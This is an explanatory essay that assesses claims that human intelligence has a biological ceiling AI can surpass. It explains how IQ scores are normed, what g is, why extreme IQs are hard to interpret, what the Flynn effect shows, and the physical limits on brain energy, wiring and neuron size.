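# Is human intelligence a biological ceiling that AI can exceed? How to judge the claim, and the IQ-by-occupation tables used with it

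## The claim to be judged, and how an IQ score is made

An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a score for a person's rank on a mental test within a reference population. Test publishers set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. About 2% of people score above 130 and about 2% below 70. Psychologists built the tests for people, and clinicians rely heavily on them to diagnose intellectual disability. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now also use the scale to describe AI systems' abilities and to forecast when those systems will overtake people and which jobs they will do.

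A full forecast of this kind has four premises:

1. Biology limits human intelligence.
2. The limit lies at some particular IQ.
3. IQ levels correspond to occupations.
4. An AI system can have a place on the same IQ scale.

Published versions often contain only part of the argument. Loeb (2018), in *Limits of Human Intelligence*, states premise 1, that humans, like any other animal species, have a genetically defined range of innate intelligence, which some 5,000 years of civilisation have not changed much. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* traces the limit to the noisy chemical signalling of neurons. VentureBeat's *Have we reached peak human* (2024) starts instead from premise 4. It cited AI results on standard IQ tests and predicted that a model would out-reason more than half of all adults within the year, and that an AI that outperforms every individual human would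 soon follow. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also described AI progress in terms of IQ per year, and the website AI IQ gives scores to current models.

Different conclusions need different premises. The conclusion that AI will pass all humans requires a score for the AI (premise 4) and a top human score to compare it with. Premise 2 provides a top human score, though the highest score among living people would work as well. If the top human score cannot rise much (premise 1), the AI's lead would last. The link between IQ and occupation (premise 3) is not needed, because an AI could outscore everyone on reasoning tests whether or not surgeons have higher IQs than clerks. The conclusion that AI will do a given job does require that link, along with a score for the AI. It requires no premise about biology, because software could take over bookkeeping even if human intelligence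 had no upper limit.

Both forecasts also depend on AI scores continuing to rise, which is not one of the four premises. A false premise removes one reason to believe a forecast, but the forecast may still come true. An employer can, for example, test an AI on bookkeeping without assigning it an IQ.

### From test answers to an IQ

Three of the four premises mention IQ, so a reader needs to know what goes into an IQ score. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, now in its fifth edition (WAIS-5), is a sensible example because Wechsler's scales have been the most popular IQ tests worldwide for more than half a century. The WAIS-5 has 20 short subtests. In Similarities, for instance, the examinee explains what two things have in common, and in Block Design she copies patterns with coloured blocks. The examiner gives points for each item, and the total is the raw score.

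A raw score of 31 on Similarities has no meaning until it is compared with other people's scores. Publishers therefore give the test to a norm sample, whose results determine how raw scores convert to IQ points. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) report in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* that the sample for this test was 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, tested between February 2023 and January 2024. Each age band up to 69 had 180 people, and each band from 70 upwards had 100. The publisher, Pearson, matched the sample to the US census by sex, ethnicity, education and region.

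The publisher converts raw scores using percentiles. For each raw score, it works out what percentage of the examinee's age group scored the same or lower. It then finds the point on the normal (bell-shaped) curve that has the same percentage below it, and reads off how many SDs that point lies above or below the average. If that number is *z*, the score on a single subtest, known as a scaled score, is 10 + 3*z*, and an IQ is 100 + 15*z*. Even if the raw scores bunched at one end, the converted scores would still be roughly normal, so the bell curve of IQ scores is largely a product of the conversion.

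Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024), a specimen for an invented woman of 70, supplies numbers to follow. Her 31 raw points on Similarities put her at the 91st percentile of her age group. On the normal curve, 91% of the area lies below *z* = 1.33, so her scaled score is 10 + (3 × 1.33), or 14. Six more subtests enter the IQ:

| Subtest | Scaled score |
|---|---|
| Similarities | 14 |
| Vocabulary | 15 |
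| Block Design | 11 |
| Matrix Reasoning | 12 |
| Figure Weights | 10 |
| Digit Sequencing | 9 |
| Coding | 11 |
| Sum | 82 |

Someone who was exactly average on all seven would have a sum of 70. In Pearson's conversion table, a sum of 82 corresponds to an IQ of 111, which is the 77th percentile, with a 95% confidence interval from 106 to 116. This IQ combines fairly uneven results. She is at the 95th percentile on Vocabulary and the 37th on Digit Sequencing, a memory task.

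### The comparison group

This procedure compares her with other people, not with a fixed standard. Her 31 raw points on Block Design give her a scaled score of 11 among people her own age, which is the 63rd percentile. Pearson also compares her with people aged 20 to 34, and in that group the same 31 points give her a scaled score of only 8, about the 25th percentile.

Age norms hide differences of this size by design, because the average 80-year-old and the average 25-year-old both receive an IQ of 100. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) removed the age adjustment by scoring 1,660 adults of all ages on the conversion tables for ages 25 to 34. Processing speed fell steadily from the early twenties and was more than one SD below its peak by the mid-sixties. Verbal skills peaked at 45 to 54. The data compare different people at one point in time, so some of the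 gap may reflect differences between generations, even though the study adjusted for education.

Adjusting for education also changes the rank. In Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report with Demographically Referenced Scores* (2026), another invented 70-year-old has an IQ of 94. That places her at the 34th percentile for her age, but at the 21st when Pearson takes her 16 years of education into account.

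Norms also go out of date. For about a century, Americans gained roughly 3 IQ points a decade on a fixed set of norms (the Flynn effect). At that rate, an average person today would score about 130 on norms from a hundred years ago. The rise may have slowed recently. Winter and colleagues looked at 186 people who took both the fourth and fifth editions of the Wechsler scale and found a gain of only 1.2 points a decade. They caution that the sample was small and that the result does not carry over to children. *To g or Not to g?*, a study of ages 7 to 15, estimates gains of about three points a decade and finds that scores dropped whenever children moved to a re-normed version of the test.

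This matters for premise 2 because a claim that human intelligence stops at, say, IQ 200 is incomplete until the forecaster names the test, the year of its norms and the age group. The rarity of such a score is a further difficulty. The Flynn effect does not by itself refute premise 1, since people can get better at tests without any change in what a brain could do at its best.

### g and the correlations between tests

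Adding seven subtests into one number makes sense because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, documented the pattern among pupils at a preparatory school, comparing their standing in school subjects with their ability to tell musical tones apart. He expressed the results as correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of scores have no consistent relation and 1 means that they rise and fall in exact step. Four of his measures give this table:

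| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| English | 0.78 | | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | | 0.45 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |

Every correlation in the table is positive, even those for pitch, which has no obvious connection with Greek and Latin. One common factor can account for nearly all of these correlations. Suppose classics depends on the factor with a strength of 0.94, English with 0.82, mathematics with 0.75 and pitch with 0.66. The product of any two of these strengths is then within 0.05 of the correlation in the table, so four numbers approximately reproduce all six correlations. For classics and English, the product is 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.77, and the observed correlation is 0.78. Psychologists call this factor *g*, for general intelligence.

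Modern data show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,112 Hungarians aged 12 to 90 who had taken 15 Wechsler subtests. All the correlations between subtests were positive, from 0.30 to 0.75. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, and narrower abilities and measurement error account for the rest.

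A person's IQ depends partly on how strongly the subtests correlate. The woman in Pearson's first specimen report had a sum of 82, which is 12 above the average. If the seven subtests were uncorrelated, most people's strong and weak results would cancel out, the sums would have an SD of only 7.9, and hers would be unusual enough for an IQ of about 123. In the Hungarian data, the nearest equivalents of the seven subtests correlate at 0.54 on average, which raises the SD of the sums to 16.4. Twelve points are then 0.73 SD, and the IQ comes out at 111, the figure in Pearson's report. The exact match is partly luck, since the report is for an American test and the correlations come from Hungarian data on the previous edition, but correlations between subtests affect IQ in this way generally.

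g shows that mental abilities vary together across people, but not why. Spearman himself wrote of a common function "or group of Functions" and left its nature outside his study. More than a century later, most researchers accept g as a description of the correlations, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* reports, but they still disagree about whether it reflects mental energy, mental speed or something else. Schmank and colleagues point out that a general factor follows mathematically from positive correlations, so finding one cannot show that a single ability caused them.

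Rival theories explain the correlations between test scores without a single cause. Sampling theory says that any two tests use some of the same basic processes, and that this overlap makes their scores correlate. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea back to 1916. Process overlap theory is a recent version, in which many tests use general-purpose processes, such as the control of attention, alongside more specialised ones. Mutualism holds that separate abilities help one another grow as a person develops. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary.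 The competing g model does not predict this pattern.

None of this settles the matter. The mutualism study covers two abilities over a short period of life. In the Hungarian data, a network of directly linked abilities fitted better than a model with g at the top. But Schmank and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because they let the data shape the network and fixed the structure of the g model beforehand.

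The dispute still matters for the forecast. If g were one physical property of the brain, such as the speed of its signals, a biological ceiling on intelligence would be fairly simple to define as the limit of that property. If g sums up many overlapping processes, each may have its own limit, and those limits may not all correspond to a single IQ. In either case, the correlations come from human populations, so we can't infer from them that a machine that does well on one subtest will do well on the rest. Premise 4 depends on some such inference.

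### Ranks and equal units

Forecasters who plot AI progress in IQ points treat the points like metres. In *Unmuddled Measurement*, Beaujean distinguishes scales by what we can conclude from their numbers. On an ordinal scale, a higher number means only that there is more of the attribute. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also mean equal differences in the attribute. On a ratio scale, such as length, a number twice as large means twice the amount.

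Researchers dispute whether IQ is an interval scale. Alfred Binet, who with Théodore Simon made the first intelligence scale in 1905, wrote that the scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence" and offered instead a hierarchy among diverse intelligences. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) defends him. A metre is the same length whether it is added to ten metres or to a hundred. On a mathematics test, though, a harder item calls for different knowledge or a different strategy from an easier one, and the next item up calls for something different again. The steps between levels therefore differ in kind and can't be called equal. Michell concludes that scores only rank people, though he grants that a ranking is enough for most practical decisions.

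He is among the strongest critics of mental measurement, and many testers disagree with him. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), which comes from a test publisher with an interest in the answer, treats IQ as an interval scale whose points can be averaged. The way the score is made supports a weaker claim. The formula makes IQ points equal in SDs, but an SD describes how widely people's scores are spread, not how much ability separates them. Going from 100 to 115 takes someone past 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 takes them past about 2%.

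The two sides agree that IQ scores can't show that one person or machine is "twice as intelligent" as another. Zero on the IQ scale is the point 100 below an average that publishers chose to call 100, not an absence of intelligence. An IQ of 140 is double an IQ of 70, but on the scale that Wechsler's subtests use, with an average of 10 and an SD of 3, the same two ranks become 18 and 4, and the higher number is four and a half times the lower. By contrast, a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit.

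## How to read a very high IQ score

Premise 2 requires a figure for the highest IQ a human can have, which could mean three different things. The test ceiling is the highest score possible on a given test. The population maximum is the highest IQ we would expect to find in a population of a given size. The biological ceiling is the limit that the human brain and body impose on cognitive ability. Premise 2 is about the biological ceiling, but figures such as 160 or 195 come from test design and population size.

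### The test ceiling

Most professional IQ tests have a maximum score between 145 and 160. Warne, the chief scientist of the test publisher RIOT IQ, explains that so few people score above 160 that a publisher would have to test several hundred thousand people to check that a test works at that level. Even a sample of 300,000 would contain only nine or ten people who score that high. Actual norm samples are far smaller. A WAIS-5 age band has 180 people, and the rank of the best scorer corresponds to an IQ of about 138 on the normal curve. Above that level, the conversion from raw scores to IQ depends on neighbouring age bands and on extending the curve past the data.

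Publishers can extend the top of an IQ scale a long way. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raised the top of the WISC-V, the Wechsler scale for children, at the request of the National Association for Gifted Children. The highest possible composite score is now 210, and the highest score on a single subtest rose from 19 to 28. A 28 is six SDs above average, a rank of one in a billion. An IQ of 210 would be a rank of one in about 9 trillion, which is roughly a thousand times the number of people alive. The norms drew on data from 2,200 ordinary children, 16 of whom had at least one composite score of 150 or more, and 108 children whom psychologists had identified as highly gifted. The highest full-scale IQ among the 108 was 162.

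The conversion tables also show how few questions separate the top ranks. Similarities has a maximum of 46 raw points. A child who has just turned eleven gets a scaled score of 19 for 42 points and 23 for all 46. Those four points move the child from a rank of one in 741 to one in about 136,000. A six-year-old with 46 points gets the maximum scaled score of 28, which an eleven-year-old can't reach on this subtest because there are no more questions to answer.

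### The population maximum

The normal curve determines how rare each score is. The last column of this table applies the curve to a world population of 8.2 billion.

| IQ | SDs above average | One person in | Expected number worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 44 | 187 million |
| 145 | 3 | 741 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 3.5 million | 2,350 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 billion | 8 |
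| 195 | 6.33 | 8.3 billion | 1 |

A score of 145 is 17 times as rare as one of 130, while a score of 190 is about 290 times as rare as one of 175.

We estimate the highest IQ in a population by finding the score that only one person should reach. In a population of 8.2 billion, that is the score with 1 in 8.2 billion of the normal curve above it. This corresponds to *z* = 6.33, or an IQ of 100 + (15 × 6.33) = 195. By the same method, Warne puts the top American, one person in 330 million, at 187. The actual top score would vary by chance, falling between about 192 and 202 in nine out of ten random populations of 8.2 billion.

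Population size has little effect on the maximum IQ score. A world of one billion people would have a maximum of 190. Doubling today's population would add 1.6 points, and multiplying it by ten would add about 5.

This "cap" follows from the number of people alive and the definition of the scale. If someone ranked all 8.2 billion people at darts and converted the ranks in the same way, the best player would also score 195, whatever the physical limits on human darts skill. The calculation also treats humanity as one reference population, whereas publishers norm their tests on single countries. It may be true that no human can score much above 200, but this doesn't show how intelligent a human brain could be. An AI that beat the best living person on a test would have exceeded the highest human score on that test, but the biological ceiling could still be anywhere above that score.

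### Why norming cannot reveal a biological ceiling

Converting ranks to IQs always produces a normal curve, so the IQs don't reflect the size of the gaps between people's raw scores. Suppose two worlds of 8.2 billion people each hold a week-long problem-solving contest. In the first, where people are close to the limit of what a brain can do, the winner solves 400 problems and the runner-up 399. In the second, the winner solves 4,000 and the runner-up 1,500. A publisher who converts ranks to IQs would give both winners 195 and both runners-up about 193, so the IQs can't show which world is close to the limit.

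A hard limit might still show up in the raw scores if many of the top scorers solved exactly the same number of problems. A publisher would normally conclude from such a pile-up that the test lacked hard questions, and would add some. If the pile-up persisted however many were added, that would be some evidence of a limit. But a pile-up could only appear if enough people in the sample were near the limit. If the limit affected one person in a million, a norm sample of 2,200 would almost certainly include none of them.

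### Measurement error

Every test score includes some luck, such as a correct guess or a good night's sleep. People with very high scores are more likely to have had good luck than bad on the test, so their scores tend to fall on a second test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The expected fall depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that does not come from error. With reliability *r*, the best estimate of a person's true score is 100 + *r* × (score − 100).

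The Psychological Corporation's *WISC–IV Technical Manual #2* (2003) gives a reliability of 0.97 for the full-scale IQ and 0.88 for the processing speed score. A child who scores 160 therefore has an estimated true score of 158 on the full scale, or 153 on processing speed. Confidence intervals also shift toward the average. In a sample *WISC-V Score Report*, the standard error is 3 points, and an IQ of 97 has a 95% interval from 91 to 103. The same calculation gives an IQ of 160 an interval from 152 to 163, most of which is below 160.

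These adjustments are small, but the reliabilities describe whole norm samples, in which hardly anyone scores near 160. The error is probably larger at the top, where one or two questions can change a child's rank a lot. Retests after several years show bigger falls. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following children who had scored above 140 on his Stanford–Binet IQ test. When 503 of them took the test again at high-school age, their scores had fallen by 9 points on average. Part of that fall may reflect real changes in the children as they grew up.

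### Ratio IQs

Some of the most famous high scores come from an older definition of IQ. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. In the 1980s the Guinness Book of Records listed the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant at 228. By her account, she took the Stanford–Binet at ten and reached a mental age of 22 years and 10 months, which gives 22.8 ÷ 10 × 100 = 228.

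On the modern scale, only about one person in 140 quadrillion would score 228, and far fewer people than that have ever lived, but on the old scale the score means only that a ten-year-old performed like an average adult of nearly 23. She later scored 186 on the Mega Test. Its author placed her 5.4 standard deviations above average and counted 16 points per standard deviation. At 15 points per standard deviation, the same rank gives a score of 181. Psychologists have criticised the test's design and scoring. Guinness dropped its "Highest IQ" category in 1990 after concluding that IQ tests were too unreliable to single out one record holder.

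High ratio IQs were also more common than equally high scores are today. In the standardisation of the 1937 Stanford–Binet, about 1.3% of the children scored 140 or more, compared with 0.4% on the modern scale. The ratio doesn't make sense for adults, because if average performance stops rising at 20, an average 40-year-old has a ratio IQ of 50.

### What the Flynn effect shows about limits

The Flynn effect, the rise in scores on fixed norms, extends beyond the United States. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples, totaling almost 4 million people from 31 countries. On average, scores rose by 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, a total of about two standard deviations. Scores on reasoning tasks that need little prior knowledge rose by 4.1 points a decade, and scores on tests of knowledge by 2.1.

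A population's genes cannot change that fast. The period covers about four generations, so genes would have had to add about 7 points per generation. Breeders estimate the gain per generation by multiplying the heritable share of the variation by the parents' average advantage over their whole generation. If half of the variation in IQ were heritable, parents would have needed to average 14 or 15 points above their generation. That is roughly the advantage they would have had if only the top 40% of each generation had had children, and no selection close to that strong took place.

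Norwegian data allow a more direct check. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg report that the average score of male conscripts rose for several decades, then declined among men born after 1975. Their original study, *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), used conscription tests to compare brothers born from 1962 to 1991. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have the most children cannot produce a trend between older and younger brothers. The full rise, turning point and decline still appeared within families. Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that any genetic effects were negligible, but they leave open which environmental causes were responsible.

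Other countries have seen declines too. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries. Some of the decline may come from the tests. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions outdated vocabulary and reliance on digital tools for arithmetic as possible reasons for Norway's falling scores. Ageing tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports falling reasoning scores on a test that measured the same thing in the same way throughout the period.

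The slowdown in score gains is weak evidence that people are reaching a biological ceiling. The people whose scores levelled off were mostly average, and millions of others already score 45 points higher. A ceiling would also not explain why scores fell. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* suggests a simpler explanation, which is that better nutrition and medical care may already have delivered most of the gains they can.

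If the top scores had risen as much as the average since 1909, today's maximum of 195 would be about 224 on the 1909 norms. But they may have risen much less. The Nordic review reports that Danish gains between the 1950s and the 1980s occurred mainly among lower scorers. The Flynn effect therefore shows that the environment can raise average test performance by two SDs, but not how much it has raised the top scores.

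### Does "IQ 300" mean anything?

An IQ of 300 is 13.3 standard deviations above average, a rank of about one in 10<sup>40</sup>, but only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. Writers on genetic enhancement and on AI sometimes use such scores anyway, and they disagree about whether the scores mean anything.

Sceptics argue that an IQ is a person's rank among other people. No rank is higher than first, so IQs of 250, 300 and 1,000 would all mean that the person outperformed everybody. The sceptics compare IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. A mineral harder than diamond would go to the top, but the scale would not show how much harder it was. This fits Michell's view that mental tests only rank people.

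The opposing side points to plant breeding. Suppose a field of maize averages 10% protein with an SD of 1%. Breeders who select the highest-protein plants for many generations might reach 18%, which is 8 SDs above the original average. That description is accurate even though no one would have found such a plant in the original field. But it is accurate because protein has its own unit, so a chemist can measure it without comparing the plant with others.

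Some mental tests measure a countable quantity, such as how many digits a person can repeat, how many milliseconds she takes to respond or how many words she knows. Suppose adults repeat seven digits on average, with an SD of 1.5. Someone who repeated 27 digits would be 13.3 SDs above average, which is 300 on the IQ scale, and that score would have a clear meaning as a measure of her memory for digits. But an IQ combines several abilities, and she might be only 4 SDs above average in vocabulary. To combine the two results, we would need a rule for weighting them. Within the human range, the correlations between subtests help to supply that rule. Nobody has measured those correlations among people at 13 SDs, so two researchers who made different assumptions about them could give the same person IQs of 250 and 600.

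Item response theory, which models test questions statistically, offers another way to extend the scale. It places people and questions on a single scale, so that a person's chance of solving a question depends on the distance between them. It can extend the scale upwards as long as someone sometimes solves the harder questions. If nobody has solved a question, we know only that it is harder than the rest. Chess partly solves this problem with the Elo system, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%. A strong engine can play a slightly weaker one, which plays a weaker one still, and so on down to human players. But errors build up along the chain, and engines make different kinds of mistakes from people.

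"IQ 300" is meaningful only if ability can be measured without relying on rank, the relations between different abilities hold well beyond the people tested so far, and testers agree on how to combine those abilities. If any of these conditions fails, the sceptics are right. The same conditions apply to genetic predictions that go beyond the present human range and to AI scores based on how rare a result is.

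Some sceptics add that a person with an IQ of 300 would be no more able than one with 250, because the skull has limited space and the brain has limited energy. This may be true, but it needs biological evidence because it does not follow from the definition of IQ.

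## How to judge whether biology limits human intelligence

Premise 1, that biology limits human intelligence, is almost certainly true in a weak sense. A brain has a finite number of cells and a finite food supply, and its signals travel at a finite speed. The forecast that an AI's lead will last depends on the stronger claim that the limit is close to what the best living minds can do.

It also matters whether the limit is hard or soft. The speed of light is a hard limit, because nothing can exceed it however much energy we use. The size of a car's fuel tank is a soft limit, because the tank can be bigger if the car carries more weight and less luggage. Most of the known constraints on brains resemble the fuel tank. A better brain would have drawbacks, but ones that were ruinous for a Stone Age forager may be trivial today.

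### Energy

The brain makes up 2% of body weight but burns 20% of the calories the body uses at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). In newborns, it burns 65%. Communication between cells uses 80% of the energy in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* gives the same 2% and 20% figures, and adds that the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons.

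The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 10% more neurons would need another 2 watts, or about 41 kilocalories a day. That is about half a small banana. Twice as many neurons would need another 410 kilocalories a day. Needing that much more food could kill a forager's child in a hungry winter, but most people in rich countries could easily eat it.

A bigger brain also produces more heat and needs more blood. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that neither is a serious obstacle, because blood cools the brain, and the heart and vessels could evolve to deliver more blood. He cites an estimate that heat and metabolism alone would not limit brain size until the brain was at least ten times its present size.

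Thermodynamics sets a hard limit on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer, releases a minimum amount of heat called the Landauer limit. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo calculate that the human brain's information handling needs at least 2.37 watts, a figure they describe as a rough reference. The brain uses about 3 watts on computing and communication, so they put its efficiency at 79% and conclude that evolution has almost reached the limit. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, calls the study pioneering.

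The result depends heavily on what counts as a bit. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.97 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, according to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026). To reach 2.37 watts, the brain would have to erase 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per second, or about 9 billion per neuron. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. Counting synapses, the contact points between neurons, gives a higher total, but if each of 10<sup>15</sup> synapses rewrote five bits five times a second, the minimum power would still be less than a ten-thousandth of a watt. Ma and Guo get their much higher figure because they treat each new stretch of a neuron's voltage curve as erasing the old one. Even if they are right, a brain that can't become more efficient could still do more by using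 more energy.

### Wiring and signal delay

Adding neurons also means adding connections. If every unit in a network sent a link to every other unit, 100 units would need 9,900 links and 200 would need 39,800. No brain is wired this fully. Hofman estimates that each processing module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from one module to any other in about two steps.

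Wiring takes up a greater share of the brain in larger-brained primates. White matter, the long fibres (axons) that carry signals between regions, makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. Hofman extends this trend to an imaginary primate with a brain of 3,000 cm³, a little over twice the human volume, and estimates that white matter would fill about half of it.

Hofman uses the same trend to estimate the brain size beyond which further growth stops helping. As the modeled brain grows, the cortex and its wiring take up a larger share of it, leaving a smaller share for everything else, including the brain stem and cerebellum. The volume left for these other parts peaks at a brain size of about 3,500 cm³ and falls to zero at about 8,750 cm³. Hofman treats the peak as the point of maximum processing capacity and puts modern humans at about two-thirds of that maximum.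 However, his model describes volumes, and processing capacity is inferred from them. The model also assumes that a larger brain would keep the present layout.

Hofman also cites a 1995 model by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, who varied how densely a human-type brain is connected and how fast its signals travel. They found that the human brain performs 20 to 30% below the best such design, which would have about twice the volume, so doubling the brain would add only 25 to 43% to its processing ability. Hofman concludes that evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, but both models leave some room for improvement.

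Signals also have to travel farther in a larger brain. They travel faster along thicker axons, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Suppose a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape. Distances grow by 26%, so signals must travel 26% faster to arrive in the same time. Each axon must then be about 59% thicker. Because it is also longer, it takes up 3.2 times as much space in a brain that is only twice as large. Myelin, a fatty insulation, reduces the problem by speeding up signals. Hofman reports that the fastest axons carry a signal across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds.

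### The noise floor of small neurons

Packing smaller neurons closer together would reduce the delays caused by distance, but smaller neurons are noisier. A neuron produces its electrical pulses by opening ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane, and heat makes individual channels flip open and shut at random. These errors average out when a neuron has many channels, but a smaller neuron has fewer. If 10,000 channels are each open half the time at random, the share that is open varies by about half a percentage point. With 100 channels, it varies by about five points.

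Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that this noise overwhelms axons thinner than 150 to 200 nanometres, Scientific American reports. At that width, a single channel that opens by accident can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

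This is the closest thing to a hard limit among the physical constraints, but it applies only to the width of an axon, not to how many axons a brain has or how they are connected. Everyone's neurons face the same noise floor, yet people's IQs differ widely. A 2009 brain-imaging study led by Martijn van den Heuvel found higher IQs in people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate stops, which suggests that layout makes some difference.

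Evolution has also improved the brain's layout before. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only 60% more neurons. In primates, most cortical neurons stay nearly the same size, so a brain twice as large has about twice as many neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. A biologist who had studied only rodents might have mistaken this for a physical limit on mammalian intelligence.

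### Skull size and birth

The fossil record makes it doubtful that human brains are now as large as birth allows. Birth is often given as the reason brains stopped growing, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which upright walking has kept narrow. *Messing with the mind* puts the current average volume of the human braincase at about 1,350 ml, three times what it was 3 million years ago. But *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports an average of 1,499 ml for 29 people of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. Ten late Neanderthals averaged 1,567 ml, and both groups were born without hospitals.

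Much of the brain's growth takes place after birth, so adult brain size does not depend only on the width of the pelvis. Hofman thinks the adult brain could grow further without a radical change in development before and around birth. The drawbacks would include a longer childhood and later reproduction. Natural selection selects against both, but parents today may not mind them. Surgeons can also deliver babies with large heads by caesarean section.

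The same fossils are also a reason not to equate brain size with intelligence. The average braincase has shrunk since the Upper Palaeolithic, even as people invented writing, mathematics and science.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measure the brain by its output instead of its parts. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist handles 10 bits per second. A record holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorised the cube in 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards at record speed takes 17.7 bits per second. Most of the tasks they list come out between 5 and 50 bits per second, even though the senses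 take in about a billion bits per second.

Weak hardware does not seem to cause this apparent biological speed limit. Zheng and Meister point out that one neuron can transmit information as fast as the whole person does. They also reject the idea that the brain needs billions of neurons to average out noise, since single neurons are quite precise. Storage is not the bottleneck either. Someone who memorised 10 bits every second for a hundred years would collect less than 4 gigabytes, and the brain's synapses could hold around 50 terabytes.

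"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" suggests that the brain is slow because it follows only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food, and an animal that can be in only one place has little use for several plans at once. Human thinking may have inherited that design, in which case the limit comes from the brain's evolutionary history. It could be quite firm in practice, though a different architecture might not have it.

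Critics have questioned how much of the brain's work the figure covers. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. A typist who hits a key harder adds no information, because the text stays the same.

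A bigger problem for the forecast is that bits per second do not measure how good a decision is. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, choosing one conveys at most 4.9 bits, whether the player is a grandmaster or a beginner. If both take a minute per move, their rates are the same, but the grandmaster still wins. A cap on the rate therefore doesn't imply a cap on intelligence.

### Why evolution may have left gains unused

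Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most surviving offspring, and high intelligence only sometimes does that. Millions of years of selection therefore need not have made the brain as intelligent as biology allows. Deep concentration, for example, may help a person on a reasoning test but stop her from hearing a lion approach. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about speed. Our ancestors' surroundings changed slowly enough that thinking at 10 bits per second was sufficient, so faster thinkers may have gained little.

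Evolution also has to build on what already exists. Heinrich Reichert, a neurobiologist at the University of Basel, compares this to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. The organisms at every intermediate stage have to survive and reproduce, so evolution may not reach a better design if the steps towards it are worse than the current one.

There is some evidence that biology does limit intelligence. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, notes that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision, navigation and remembering sequences of events, although their brains look very different. When separate lineages converge on one solution, it is often because small changes to it no longer help, and that may well be true of these circuits. But we can't infer from this how many copies of a circuit a well-fed animal could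 use, and humans already use far more than bees do.

Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, with each further improvement requiring more resources and achieving less. The evidence on energy, wiring and delay fits this view better than it fits a fixed ceiling.

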